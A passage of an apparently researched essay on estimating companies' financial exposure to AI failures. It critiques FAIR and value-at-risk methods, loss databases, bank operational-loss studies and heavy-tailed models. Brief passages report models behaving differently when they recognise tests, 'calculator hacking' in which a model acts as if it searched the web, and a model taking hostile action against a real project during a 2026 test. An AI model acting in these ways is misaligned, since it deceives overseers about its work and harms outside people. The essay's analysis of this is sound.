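This makes some sense because regulators investigate harms that a company may prefer not to look for, and there are years of published GDPR fines to study. But a fine can reflect harm only in cases that reach a regulator, and even then it also depends on the company's turnover and conduct. There is hardly any record of fines for discrimination by AI systems. Enríquez expects future fines by national AI authorities to provide data, but for now the analyst has to guess how those authorities will fine companies.

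The paper also uses the average of two amounts, one for data protection and one for fairness. But a single incident could breach both laws and bring both fines, in which case the analyst should add the two amounts.

### The "worst annual loss"

Enríquez's main result is an AI value at risk of $81,589, which the paper calls the "worst annual loss" at the 95% level. A reader who knows the usual definition of value at risk would expect only one year in twenty to be worse. However, Enríquez first discards the simulated years below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, on the grounds that the results are unstable at both ends, and then takes the 95th percentile of the years that remain. Those years make up the middle 80% of the distribution, so the figure's real position is:

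0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.86

The "worst annual loss" of $81,589 is the 86th percentile of all years, so about one year in seven is worse. By the paper's own numbers, one year in ten exceeds $87,879, so the true 95% value at risk must be higher than that.

Only 50 of 1,000 simulated years lie beyond the 95th percentile, so a second run would give a somewhat different value at risk. Simulating more years makes the estimate more stable, and a laptop can simulate 100,000 in seconds. Cutting off the top tenth of years removes the ones that value at risk is meant to describe.

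The mistake has little effect here because the inputs have low maximums. Even with every input at its maximum, the loss would be 10 × ($8,000 + $14,000) = $220,000. The mistake matters far more when a few rare losses make up most of the total. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely years, 900 had no loss and one had a loss of 2 billion. Enríquez's cut would discard all 100 years with losses, and the "worst annual loss" would be zero.

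### How expert ranges set the answer

Changing one of Enríquez's inputs at a time shows how much depends on the person who chooses the ranges.

| Change to one input | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| No change | $56,000 |
| Defences at the 40th, 50th and 60th percentiles instead of the 10th, 20th and 30th | $28,000 |
| Maximum of 40 threat events a year instead of 10 | $110,000 |
| Maximum fine of $1 million instead of $14,000 | $735,000 |

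If two experts agree that five attacks a year is most likely and disagree only about the worst year, one could still report twice the loss of the other. The PERT formula gives the maximum a weight of one sixth by convention, without drawing on any data about attacks. The maximum fine has an even larger effect. A fine of $1 million is plausible, since the AI Act permits one for most breaches by any company with a turnover above about 35 million.

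Even if the estimates are well calibrated, so that each of the six ranges has a 90% chance of containing its true value, the chance that all six do is only 0.9^6, or 53%, assuming any errors are independent. The ranges also don't match the formula, because the Open Group asks for a maximum that the true value exceeds one time in twenty, while the PERT distribution gives no probability to values above the maximum. Unless the software converts one kind of maximum into the other, the simulation leaves out the worst 5% of each input.

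FAIR also assumes that the inputs are independent. Regulators considering a GDPR fine must take earlier breaches into account, so a year with ten incidents would probably bring larger fines per incident. If so, multiplying the averages underestimates the expected loss.

### From test results to yearly frequencies

AI companies may have few loss records, but they have plenty of test results. Using these to estimate how often losses occur could be misleading, especially if they come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

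Suppose 20% of a red team's attacks succeed. In FAIR's terms this is an estimate of vulnerability, and calculating an expected loss also requires the threat event frequency. At a 20% success rate, a company should expect one successful attack a year if it faces five, and a million if it faces 5 million. The 20% itself holds only if real attackers are about as skilled as the testers and make the same number of attempts. An attacker who can try ten times, with an independent 20% chance each time, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

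Many failures happen in ordinary use, without an attacker. For these, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of requests by the probability of failure to get the expected number of incidents. That number depends on what counts as a failure. Counting incoherent text adds about 61,000 incidents per million requests for OpenAI's GPT-OSS model and almost none for Google's Gemma. Counting failures to refuse a request adds about 141,000 per million for Gemma.

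The probability also has to come from requests like those real users make, but test prompts are usually much harder. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", for example, are real prompts that have caused misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 on both kinds of prompt.

| Type of disallowed output | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Test rate divided by real rate |
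|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

No single conversion factor would work for every category. Dividing the test rate by 331 gives the real rate for harassment, but the result for violence is almost four times too high, and no factor can convert a test rate of zero into a real rate of 11.4. If the example firm's 50 million users each received 100 replies a year, the real rate would mean about 3.2 million harassing replies, while the test rate would mean more than a billion.

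Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour, and it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test and about 5% of the records from real conversations.

Their alternative is to take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. That may be good enough to set priorities, but the expected loss is proportional to the frequency, so a fivefold error in the frequency carries over in full. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate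 was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall.

Rare failures are even harder to estimate because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. A product with a billion conversations a year would produce about 100 such failures. If each cost the company 1 million, the simulation would probably have missed an expected loss of 100 million a year.

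*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer by estimating the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure that testers have never seen. The estimate builds on the statistician I. J. Good's idea of counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is roughly 12 in 10,000. Li and colleagues turn this estimate into an upper limit on that chance, which stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing.

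The limit applies to real use only if the test tasks resemble what users will ask, or if the developer can correct for a known difference. Nobody knows in advance what attackers will try, or how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. The limit covers only how often new failures occur, not how much each would cost, and there is no cost estimate for a failure that nobody has seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail.

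Even an exact failure rate would supply only the first of Srivastava and Sah's three factors. To put a price on the example firm's 3.2 million harassing replies, the analyst would also need to know how many of them hurt someone, and how many of the people hurt would cost the firm money.

### The case for the method

The errors in Enríquez's example are easy to find because the paper prints its inputs. Readers can use them to work out that the defences stop almost no attacks and that the annual loss exceeds the "worst annual loss" in one year out of seven. They could not have checked either from a rating of "high" on a colour-coded chart. The Open Group's standard requires analysts to document their main assumptions and give a source for each estimate, so two analysts who disagree can find which input caused the disagreement.

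A decision may also need much less accuracy than the figure appears to have. The lender's staff review prevents 21 harmful failures a month and costs $100,000, so it pays for itself if a harmful failure costs the lender more than about $4,760 on average. Srivastava and Sah's figure of $50,000 could be ten times too high and the review would still be worth its cost. Errors can also cancel out when a company compares two safeguards. If it overestimates its fines by the same factor for both, the exposure figures are wrong, but the safeguard that prevents more fines per dollar still ranks first.

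This doesn't justify the review if the average cost to the lender is really $2,500. A defender of the formula can fairly reply that the fault lies in the choice of input. Srivastava and Sah's formula would work just as well if the severity were the applicants' losses, and a company could calculate both versions and show them side by side. FAIR's rules make this awkward because they define loss as the primary stakeholder's, but the arithmetic allows it.

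Companies can also correct a numerical estimate as evidence comes in. If Enríquez's company suffered 12 attacks next year, it would know that its maximum of ten was too low. Williams and colleagues could measure their 21-fold error because they had made their forecasts before looking at the results. For frequent failures, a few months of records may be enough to replace the experts' guesses.

Estimates for rare events take much longer to correct. Five years without an incident are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate as high as 0.6 a year. Those five years would not rule out either an expert's estimate of one incident in a hundred years or another's of one in two years, although the second gives an expected loss 50 times the first. The Open Group accepts that estimates for infrequent events rest on less data, and argues that this is true of every method of risk analysis.

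## Which harms enter the loss records

A company that distrusts its experts' guesses can look up what earlier failures cost. But databases of past losses contain payments, and a harm to a customer leads to a payment only if the customer notices it and traces it to the company, and someone then complains, sues or imposes a fine. Even then, the payment usually has to exceed a reporting threshold to be recorded.

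### From a harm to an entry

Suppose a lender's screening software wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, who then borrow elsewhere on worse terms and each end up 5,000 worse off.

| Step | Applicants left | Their combined harm |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly refuses them | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |
| They learn that the refusal was a mistake | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| They complain | 50 | 250,000 |
| They sue | 10 | 50,000 |
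| The lender pays them | 8 | 40,000 |

The lender pays 15,000 in each of the eight cases, including legal costs, for a total of 120,000. If its database only includes payments of at least 20,000, all eight are left out. If the lender treats the eight payments as one event with a common cause, the database shows a loss of 120,000, or 2.4% of the harm. If a regulator then fined the lender 3 million, the recorded loss would be 26 times as large, although the harm to the applicants would be unchanged.

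When a company loses its own money to a failure, it can discover the loss without anyone complaining, as Knight Capital did with its trading losses. Loss records are therefore fairly complete for companies' direct losses but patchy for harm to everyone else.

The threshold for recording a loss varies by database. ORX, a consortium through which banks share loss data, requires its members to report losses above €20,000, according to *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015). The software company SAS compiles a commercial database from public sources and aims to include losses above $100,000. The C$812.02 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot's false answer is far below both thresholds.

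A threshold is reasonable because recording small losses costs money. Ames and colleagues suggest that a bank should set its threshold to suit its business, so a credit card issuer with thousands of small frauds needs a lower one than a trading bank. The earlier steps are useful too, because some people who complain are mistaken, and a court that rejects a bad claim keeps a harm that never happened out of the data.

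### What banks pay for, and when

Banks have the best loss records of any industry, and harms to other people account for most of the money lost. Basel's rules sort operational losses into seven types. One type, "clients, products and business practices", covers failures to meet obligations to clients and losses from a product's design. A chatbot's false advice or a biased lending model would normally belong there. In 2015 Ames and colleagues suspected that this type dominated American banks' operational risk, but no public figures existed. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, used confidential Federal Reserve data and put its share of losses at 70.2%, about $128.7 billion. Failures in processing transactions accounted for another $32.2 billion. Fraud, system failures, workplace claims and property damage together accounted for $22.4 billion.

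Most of what banks record as operational loss depends on whether a customer, court or regulator makes them pay. Regulators became much more active after the 2008 financial crisis. By the count that Ames and colleagues use, American regulators' fines and penalties on financial institutions rose from $31.3 billion in 2012 to $43.4 billion in 2013 and a provisional $61.7 billion in 2014. Much of the money was for mortgages and other business from before or during the crisis, so the increase doesn't show that banks behaved twice as badly in 2014 as in 2012. For example, five large mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the states in 2012, several years after the lending boom had ended.

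A loss can enter the records many years after the harm begins. Wells Fargo staff had been opening accounts without customers' permission since at least 2002, but the bank didn't agree to pay $3 billion to resolve the criminal and civil investigations until February 2020. A risk manager who looked at the bank's payments in 2010 would have seen almost no sign of a practice that eventually involved millions of accounts. The Federal Reserve also barred the bank from growing beyond its 2017 size, and lifted the restriction only in June 2025. The profit Wells Fargo missed in those years may have exceeded the penalties, but databases of operational losses generally leave out forgone profit because it is not a payment.

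Because of the delay, an AI product may have no recorded losses simply because it is new. A company that launched a screening tool in 2025 and has paid nobody by the end of 2026 has learned little about how much it will eventually have to pay over the tool.

Even among banks, public sources miss most losses. McLemore and Mihov's data contain 259,408 loss events that banks reported to their supervisor. Two commercial databases that earlier researchers used, both built from public information, had about 7,300 and 2,426. The periods, companies and thresholds differ, so the comparison is rough, but the public sources clearly captured only a small fraction of what the banks reported. Nearly all the data on AI failures come from similar public sources, because no supervisor collects AI losses from companies in general.

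### Power's argument about data collection

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, anticipated much of this while the Basel rules were still being negotiated. *The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) describes how operational risk went from a leftover category, for whatever was neither market risk nor credit risk, to something banks had to hold capital against. Calculating that capital required data, and Power's central point is that banks tended to collect what they could get from their existing systems instead of what they needed.

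Banks most needed data on rare, very large losses, such as the unauthorised trading by Nick Leeson that destroyed Barings in 1995, but few had suffered one, so hardly any data existed. Payment errors and card fraud happened often enough to model, and Power found some evidence that this was partly why banks were building their databases around such events. He argues that organisations gradually come to define errors by what their systems already record, and may overlook other serious problems.

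Staff also have reasons to shape the data. If reporting a loss raises a trading desk's capital charge, the desk benefits from hiding the loss or calling it a market loss. In-house lawyers have a reason to report near misses, which make their work look more important, and a department that wants a bigger budget may exaggerate. Sharing data between banks gives each bank more events to use, but the pooled figures describe the industry, while an internal model was meant to describe one bank.

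Power distinguishes "calculative idealists", who want a figure that represents the true economic cost of a risk, from "calculative pragmatists", who use figures to direct managers' attention without claiming that the figures represent reality. The pragmatists can reasonably answer complaints about missing data by pointing out that a rough score can still start a useful conversation. This defence is weaker against the problem Power describes, because a company that uses its loss records to direct its attention will look hardest at the failures it already records.

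Power relied mainly on policy documents and practitioners' commentary, and he did not measure how many losses banks hid. He seems to have been too pessimistic about ordinary losses, since the supervisory database shows that American banks later recorded them in large numbers, under regular checks by Federal Reserve staff and their own auditors. His argument now fits AI companies better than it fits those banks. A company that runs a chatbot can easily count refunds and support tickets. To count the customers who believed a false answer and never came back, it would have to review the conversations and contact people who haven't complained, and no supervisor is asking it to.

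### Incidents, lawsuits and claims involving AI

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 in which a chatbot or similar system misbehaved and a substantial part of the conversation was public. It classified each incident by the most serious consequence for the company that deployed the system. That consequence was reputational damage in 87% of cases, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in two cases.

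The Basel definition excludes reputational risk, so a bank that applied it strictly might enter nothing for most of these incidents. It might also leave out the larger of the two financial losses. The market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion after Google's Bard chatbot made a factual error in a promotional video, but this was a paper loss to shareholders, and the company did not pay that sum to anyone. *RealHarm* counts the Air Canada case as legal liability, even though the airline did pay.

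The 87% is not the chance that a failure damages a company's reputation, because Le Jeune and colleagues could include only published incidents, and publicity is most of what damages a reputation. They acknowledge this bias and warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark. Their severity scale adds to the effect, because critical coverage in major international media makes an incident "high" severity, while refunds to a few customers make it "medium". In 69% of the incidents, the company didn't change how the system operated. Some of those failures may have been trivial, but the companies may also have calculated that a repair would cost more than a day of bad publicity.

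The number of known incidents is growing but is still far smaller than the number of failures. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection built mainly from news reports, added 148 incidents worldwide in May, June and July 2026 (numbers 1471 to 1618). At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, the example firm's 50 million users would receive about 800,000 harassing replies from a single product in the same three months. Few of those replies would do enough damage to interest a journalist, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much harm the database misses, but it does show that the number of entries can't be used as a frequency of failures.

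Popchanovska and colleagues combined three sources of news about AI incidents and found that the definitions of "harm", "risk" and "incident" differ between them. An analyst could therefore get a higher or lower incident frequency by changing databases.

Lawsuits are easier to define, but the counts still disagree. *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (PropertyCasualty360, 2026) puts the cumulative number of generative AI cases at more than 700 by late 2025. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. One incident can produce a dozen suits, and many suits concern conduct that no incident database lists, so these two figures don't show what share of incidents lead to a suit. There is more agreement that lawsuits are increasing. American lawsuits over generative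 AI rose by 978%, or nearly elevenfold, between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher Re study covered in *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026), although the starting point was low because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022.

Companies that use AI without developing it barely register in the study Sellers describes. That doesn't show they are safe, because copyright suits are unusually easy to bring. An author owns a clear legal right and can find out whether a pirate library held a particular book. American law also allows damages of at least $750 per registered work without proof of financial loss. Those conditions helped to produce Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which came to about $3,000 a book. A job applicant whom a company's software unfairly rejects has none of these advantages. Deepfake victims usually know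 about the harm, but the person responsible is often anonymous or cannot pay, so a well-documented incident may not cost any company money.

Court records also have gaps. *Visible to the Court* (2026) examines AI disputes in American federal court opinions from 2006 to 2026. In about 40% of them, the opinion mentions a system containing AI without describing the technology any further. A case settled before a judge writes anything may not appear at all, and a small claim like Moffatt's wouldn't appear either.

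Insurers see some of the payments that never reach the news, but they often record them under other categories. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that AI ranks second among the risks businesses worry about but does not make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz Commercial, the insurer that produced both findings, says AI losses are recorded under categories such as cyber, product liability, and directors' and officers' liability, and that most insurers cannot yet track them. The head of its AI claims centre calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". An insurer has a commercial interest in customers believing that, and the gap between the two rankings could also mean that businesses worry too much. But the classification problem is real, and banks faced it before insurers did. Ames and colleagues ask whether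 rigging the LIBOR interest rate was internal fraud or a bad business practice, and a bank's model could give very different results depending on the answer.

To label a loss correctly, a company needs evidence as well as a category. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) sets out that the company has to establish what the AI system had permission to do, what it actually did, and that the company suffered a loss the policy covers. If an employee used a public chatbot without telling anyone and kept no record of the conversation, the company can't show what the chatbot did. It may pay for the resulting mistake and attribute it to human error.

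### Do banks with more AI lose more?

McLemore and Mihov avoided the labelling problem by testing whether banks that invest more in AI have higher operational losses, counting losses of every kind. They studied 36 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 2010 to 2018. These companies held about 82% of the industry's assets at the end of that period. They discarded losses below $20,000 to give every bank the same threshold, and assigned each loss to the quarter in which the event began, which corrects for much of the delay between conduct and payment. They measured investment in AI by the share of a bank's employees whose CVs, patents or publications showed AI skills.

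Banks with more AI staff had larger losses. An increase of one standard deviation in AI staff, a typical difference between banks, was associated with a 24% rise in quarterly losses relative to assets. That is about $12 million a quarter for the median bank in the sample, which has $174 billion in assets. The comparison adjusts for size, growth, profitability, business mix and several other differences.

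This alone doesn't show that AI caused the losses, since a bank with a fraud problem might hire AI specialists to deal with it. McLemore and Mihov therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many AI staff a bank hires but should not affect its losses in any other way. Universities that were strong in AI research before 2010 later trained more AI graduates, and employers tend to keep recruiting from the same universities. A bank that employed many science and engineering graduates from those universities in 2010 would find it easier to hire AI staff later, whatever its losses. McLemore and Mihov used these hiring links to predict each bank's AI staffing, then tested whether the predicted staffing was associated with higher losses.

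The estimate using the instrument was about twice as large as the first, at 49% per standard deviation. If banks had been hiring in response to losses, the estimate should have fallen. One explanation for the increase is that CVs are a poor measure of AI use, which would have made the first estimate too low. Another is that banks with links to leading research universities differ in some other way that leads to expensive lawsuits. When McLemore and Mihov add controls for links to universities strong in other computer science, local labour markets, region and losses before 2010, the estimates range from 37% to 65%. Comparing each bank with itself over time, without the instrument, gives about 16%. The direction of the result looks fairly reliable, but its size depends heavily on the method.

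The results for different types of loss add up almost exactly to the overall result, so they also show where the 24% comes from.

| Type of loss | Share of the estimated rise | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 35% | 5% level |
| External fraud | 25% | 1% level |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 22% | Not significant |
| Internal fraud | 18% | Not significant |
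| Business disruption and system failures | 1% | 10% level |
| Workplace claims and damage to property | −1% | Not significant |

McLemore and Mihov name system failures, external fraud and client-related losses as the three types that drive the result. The relation for system failures is weak, and they account for only about 1% of the extra losses, so if AI did cause the rise, very little of it came from software breaking down. Most of the statistically reliable part came from fraud by outsiders and payments over the treatment of clients. Of these two, only the client payments depend on somebody making the bank pay.

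About 84% of the estimated rise came from the largest 1% of loss events, measured against each bank's assets. The $20,000 threshold therefore has little effect on estimates of what banks lose, but it matters a great deal for counting how many customers were harmed.

The effect also seems to be temporary. Losses rose about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff, with no significant effect later, which McLemore and Mihov attribute to the troubles of introducing new systems. They also conclude from this test that losses did not lead to hiring. That conclusion is a little strong, because the estimate for AI hiring in the following year is nearly half as large as the main effect and narrowly misses significance at the 10% level. Risk management seems to matter too. Among the 17 banks with risk-management scores, more AI staff went with lower losses at those scoring above the median. However,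 the scores stop in 2013, and the study carries them forward to 2018.

The banks employed very few AI specialists. Their average share of staff is given as 0.065, which must be a percentage, since 6.5% of bank employees were certainly not AI specialists in those years. That is about one employee in 1,500, with a standard deviation of roughly one in 1,000. It is hard to believe that one extra specialist per thousand employees raised losses by a quarter through their own work. More likely, the banks with more specialists were automating quickly in general. The data don't connect any particular loss with a particular AI system, and they end before banks had chatbots based on large language models. A company therefore can't apply the 24% to an AI agent in 2026.

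The study also covers only operational losses. McLemore and Mihov cite other research in which AI reduced bad loans and made companies' earnings steadier, so a bank could lose more through lawsuits and fraud and still be better off overall.

### A serious failure with no loss

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was running a security test when a model took hostile action against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists in order a series of other incidents that AI companies have announced since the attack on Hugging Face.

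The July test would add zero to a database of payments. Zero is the correct amount for what the institute or the model's developer owed anyone, but it would mislead an analyst who used it to estimate how often such a model will do something dangerous next year. The incident is among the most useful evidence available for that estimate, because it involved a real target and the institute investigated it in detail.

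*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers need data on near misses as well as on harms, lawsuits and public reports. American aviation has collected such data since 1976 through a system in which pilots and other staff report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar system for AI would help insurers estimate how often near misses happen, but an exposure figure also needs a cost. If one near miss in 50 would have led to damages of 10 million, each represents an expected loss of 200,000. If the rate is one in 5,000, each represents 2,000. The July incident isn't enough to determine which rate is closer to the truth, and the choice changes the exposure figure a hundredfold.

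## When a few rare losses decide the figure

Even a company with a complete record of its past payments would struggle to estimate how much it could lose in its worst years, because the largest losses are so rare that it may never have had one. Banks worked on this problem for about twenty years. The Basel Committee allowed them to use internal models to set their capital for operational risk, lost confidence in the results, and removed the models from its rules.

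### The loss distribution approach

By far the most common model was the loss distribution approach, which treats the cost of a year as a random sum:

yearly loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of loss events in the year, and each X is the cost of one event. Analysts usually choose a Poisson distribution for N, which needs only the average number of events a year and assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. They choose a heavy-tailed distribution for X, so that rare, very large losses account for much of the total. A common choice is the lognormal, where the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Its parameter μ sets the size of a typical loss, and σ sets how far the biggest losses stretch beyond it.

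As in FAIR, a computer then simulates many years, drawing a value for N and then that many losses for each year. But banks fitted the distributions mainly to loss records instead of using experts' ranges. A bank could do this separately for up to 56 "cells", one for each combination of Basel's seven loss types and eight business lines, and then combine the results. Its capital requirement was the 99.9% value at risk, the annual loss it would expect to exceed once in a thousand years. Ames and colleagues point out that many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data.

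Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, simulate a bank that has about 1,000 losses a year. About 990 of them are small, and the other ten come from a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. The results for their smallest bank depend heavily on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of those ten losses.

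| | σ = 2.5 | σ = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | €15 million | €21 million |
| 99.9% value at risk | €260 million | €772 million |

Raising σ by 12% adds 40% to the average loss and nearly triples the value at risk. The value at risk rises so sharply because it depends mostly on one extreme loss. At ten heavy-tailed losses a year, the bank has 10,000 of them in 1,000 years, so its one-in-a-thousand year is roughly the year with a loss that only one in 10,000 such losses exceeds. With μ at 10 and σ at 2.5, that loss is exp(10 + 2.5 × 3.72), or about €240 million. This is more than 90% of the value at risk, and the year's other thousand or so losses make up the rest.

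In ten years this bank would record about 100 heavy-tailed losses. Even if it knew exactly which losses these were, its estimate of σ would have a standard error of about 0.18, so 2.5 and 2.8 are less than two standard errors apart. Even with ten years of perfect records, the bank couldn't reliably tell whether it needed €260 million or €772 million.

### One set of records, three capital figures

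Ames and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They describe an unnamed American bank that modelled one of its cells with a lognormal distribution. Fitting the distribution means finding the pair of μ and σ that makes the recorded losses most probable. With enough data, one pair is clearly the best, but here many pairs fitted almost equally well, because a smaller typical loss with a heavier tail can produce much the same records as a larger typical loss with a lighter tail. Depending on the pair it chose, the bank could have defended capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion with about the same statistical support.

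In operational risk, outliers are the most informative records a bank has. Removing them, as statisticians often do when estimates are unstable, makes the model stable but discards that information.

Ames and Schuermann worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and Scott took part in the paper through a consulting relationship with State Street, a bank. In the paper's 2014 figures for eight American banks, State Street had the highest share of risk-weighted assets (the total that determines a bank's minimum capital) coming from operational risk, at 32%. These ties are a reason for some caution about the paper's proposals for capital relief. They matter less for the finding about model fit, since the simulated bank shows the same effect.

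One bank's loss could also raise the required capital of other banks. A bank with few large losses of its own would add other banks' losses from a consortium such as ORX, which removes names and descriptions and leaves only the region, business line and type of event. By early 2015, penalties for rigging the LIBOR interest rate had reached $5.8 billion. A bank that had never helped to set LIBOR could find those penalties among the records for its own line of business. Because the records did not identify them, the bank could hardly persuade its supervisor to leave them out. Ames and colleagues call this "data infection". Including such losses can be justified, because a bank without a LIBOR desk may have another desk where traders could collude. But the model could not account for how similar the two desks were, and the bank's required capital rose regardless.

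The capital figure also tended not to come down. Banks usually tighten their controls after a large loss, so the risk may well fall, but the model gives a higher figure because its data now include a new largest loss. In the industry's view, American regulators would let a bank's assessment of its own controls raise its required capital but not reduce it, because they feared that banks would rate themselves too highly.

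Ames and colleagues propose that regulators use data from all the banks they supervise to fix one shape of the tail for everyone. Alternatively, banks could estimate the 95% value at risk and multiply it by a set number. The 95% value is the loss in a one-in-twenty year, about which fifteen years of data contain some information. Under either proposal, though, the regulator would have to make the guess about the far tail that each bank makes now. The figures would be steadier and easier to compare, but they could still be wrong by a large factor.

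### Losses with an infinite mean

Some loss records point to a stranger problem, which is that the expected loss may not be a finite number at all. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(X > x) = (1/x)^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. At an exponent of 1, one loss in ten exceeds 10 and one in 1,000 exceeds 1,000. The mean loss is α/(α − 1) when the exponent is above 1 and infinite when it is 1 or below.

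| Measure for a single loss | α = 1.1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Loss that 1 in 100 exceeds | 66 | 167 |
| Loss that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | 534 | 2,154 |
| Average of the worst 1 in 1,000 | 5,870 | Infinite |
| Mean | 11 | Infinite |

Typical losses differ little between the two columns. But the loss at the 99.9% level is four times as large in the second column as in the first, and the mean is infinite instead of 11.

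Every loss in the second column is still finite, but an infinite mean implies that the average of a sample keeps growing with the sample size instead of settling on a fixed value. If an analyst simulates 1,000 losses with an exponent of 0.9, the average will usually be above 10. With a million losses, it will usually be above 30. Running a longer simulation therefore raises the estimate of the expected loss without making it more accurate.

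Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, drew attention to the consequences for banks early on, when published analyses of operational losses had begun to show extremely heavy tails. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates from many fields. In data that the Basel Committee gathered, the tail exponents for eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. For cyber losses, which are probably the most similar to AI losses, the estimates are between 0.6 and 0.7. Some data on cost overruns in IT projects also give exponents of 1 or less.

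No company can lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss must be finite. This is the usual objection to infinite-mean models. Chen and Wang accept that the total amount of money in the world is finite, but they use these models because the models often fit the data better. They also warn that capping the losses can give varying or misleading results.

Suppose the example firm's smallest recorded AI loss is 1 million and it caps every loss at its equity of 50 billion. The expected cost of one loss event is then 20.5 million with an exponent of 0.9 and 7.6 million with an exponent of 1.1. If a fall in its share price cut the firm's equity to 5 billion, the first figure would drop to 14.4 million, even though nothing about the AI product had changed. The cap gives the firm a finite figure to budget for, but that figure depends on its share price and on an exponent it can't measure well.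 The cap also applies only to the firm's own losses, since harm to other people can exceed the value of its shares.

### What value at risk leaves out

Expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is, but value at risk always stays finite because, as in the thousand-year example, it doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond its percentile.

Suppose the example firm's ordinary AI losses average 20 million a year and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 million. The 99.9% value at risk is 35.5 million. Adding a disaster that has a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 and would cost the firm 5 billion raises the value at risk to 36.5 million. It would be the same if the disaster cost 50 billion, which is all of the firm's equity.

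| Yearly measure | Ordinary losses only | With a 5 billion disaster | With a 50 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 20 million | 22.5 million | 45 million |
| 99.9% value at risk | 35.5 million | 36.5 million | 36.5 million |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | 37 million | 2.5 billion | 25 billion |

The small rise occurs because the disaster accounts for half of the one-in-a-thousand years beyond the value at risk. Only half as many ordinary bad years can then lie beyond it, so the value at risk moves up to the level that ordinary losses exceed in one year in 2,000. The rise could be large if the ordinary losses were themselves heavy-tailed. With a Pareto exponent of 0.9, the value at risk would more than double. Even then, the rise would be the same whether the disaster cost 5 billion or 50 billion.

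Expected shortfall reflects the disaster, and so does the expected loss, though less visibly. Both need an estimate of the disaster's probability and cost. If the firm doesn't know whether the yearly chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000, its expected shortfall could be 2.5 billion or about 290 million. Value at risk avoids most of this uncertainty, but it hardly reflects the disaster.

A firm's value at risk can be far higher than the sum of the figures for its separate products. If the firm has three products, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance a year of a 5 billion disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 667. That is above the 1 in 1,000 cutoff, so the firm's value at risk is about 5 billion. A manager who looked at each product separately would find a value at risk of only 36.5 million for each.

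With extremely heavy tails, pooling can raise value at risk even without a threshold effect of this kind. Companies normally benefit from pooling because a bad year for one product often coincides with a good year for another. When one loss dominates the total, a second product mainly gives the company a second chance of having that loss. For a Pareto exponent of 0.9, two independent losses have a combined 99.9% value at risk of roughly 4,700, compared with 4,309 when the two separate figures are added. For an exponent of 1.1, the combined figure is about 1,010, less than the separate total of 1,067. Chen and Wang report a proof that, for independent Pareto losses with an exponent of 1 or below, pooling never lowers value at risk at any percentile. A company that applies a diversification discount therefore needs to know whether the exponent for its losses is above 1.

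### Why Basel withdrew the models

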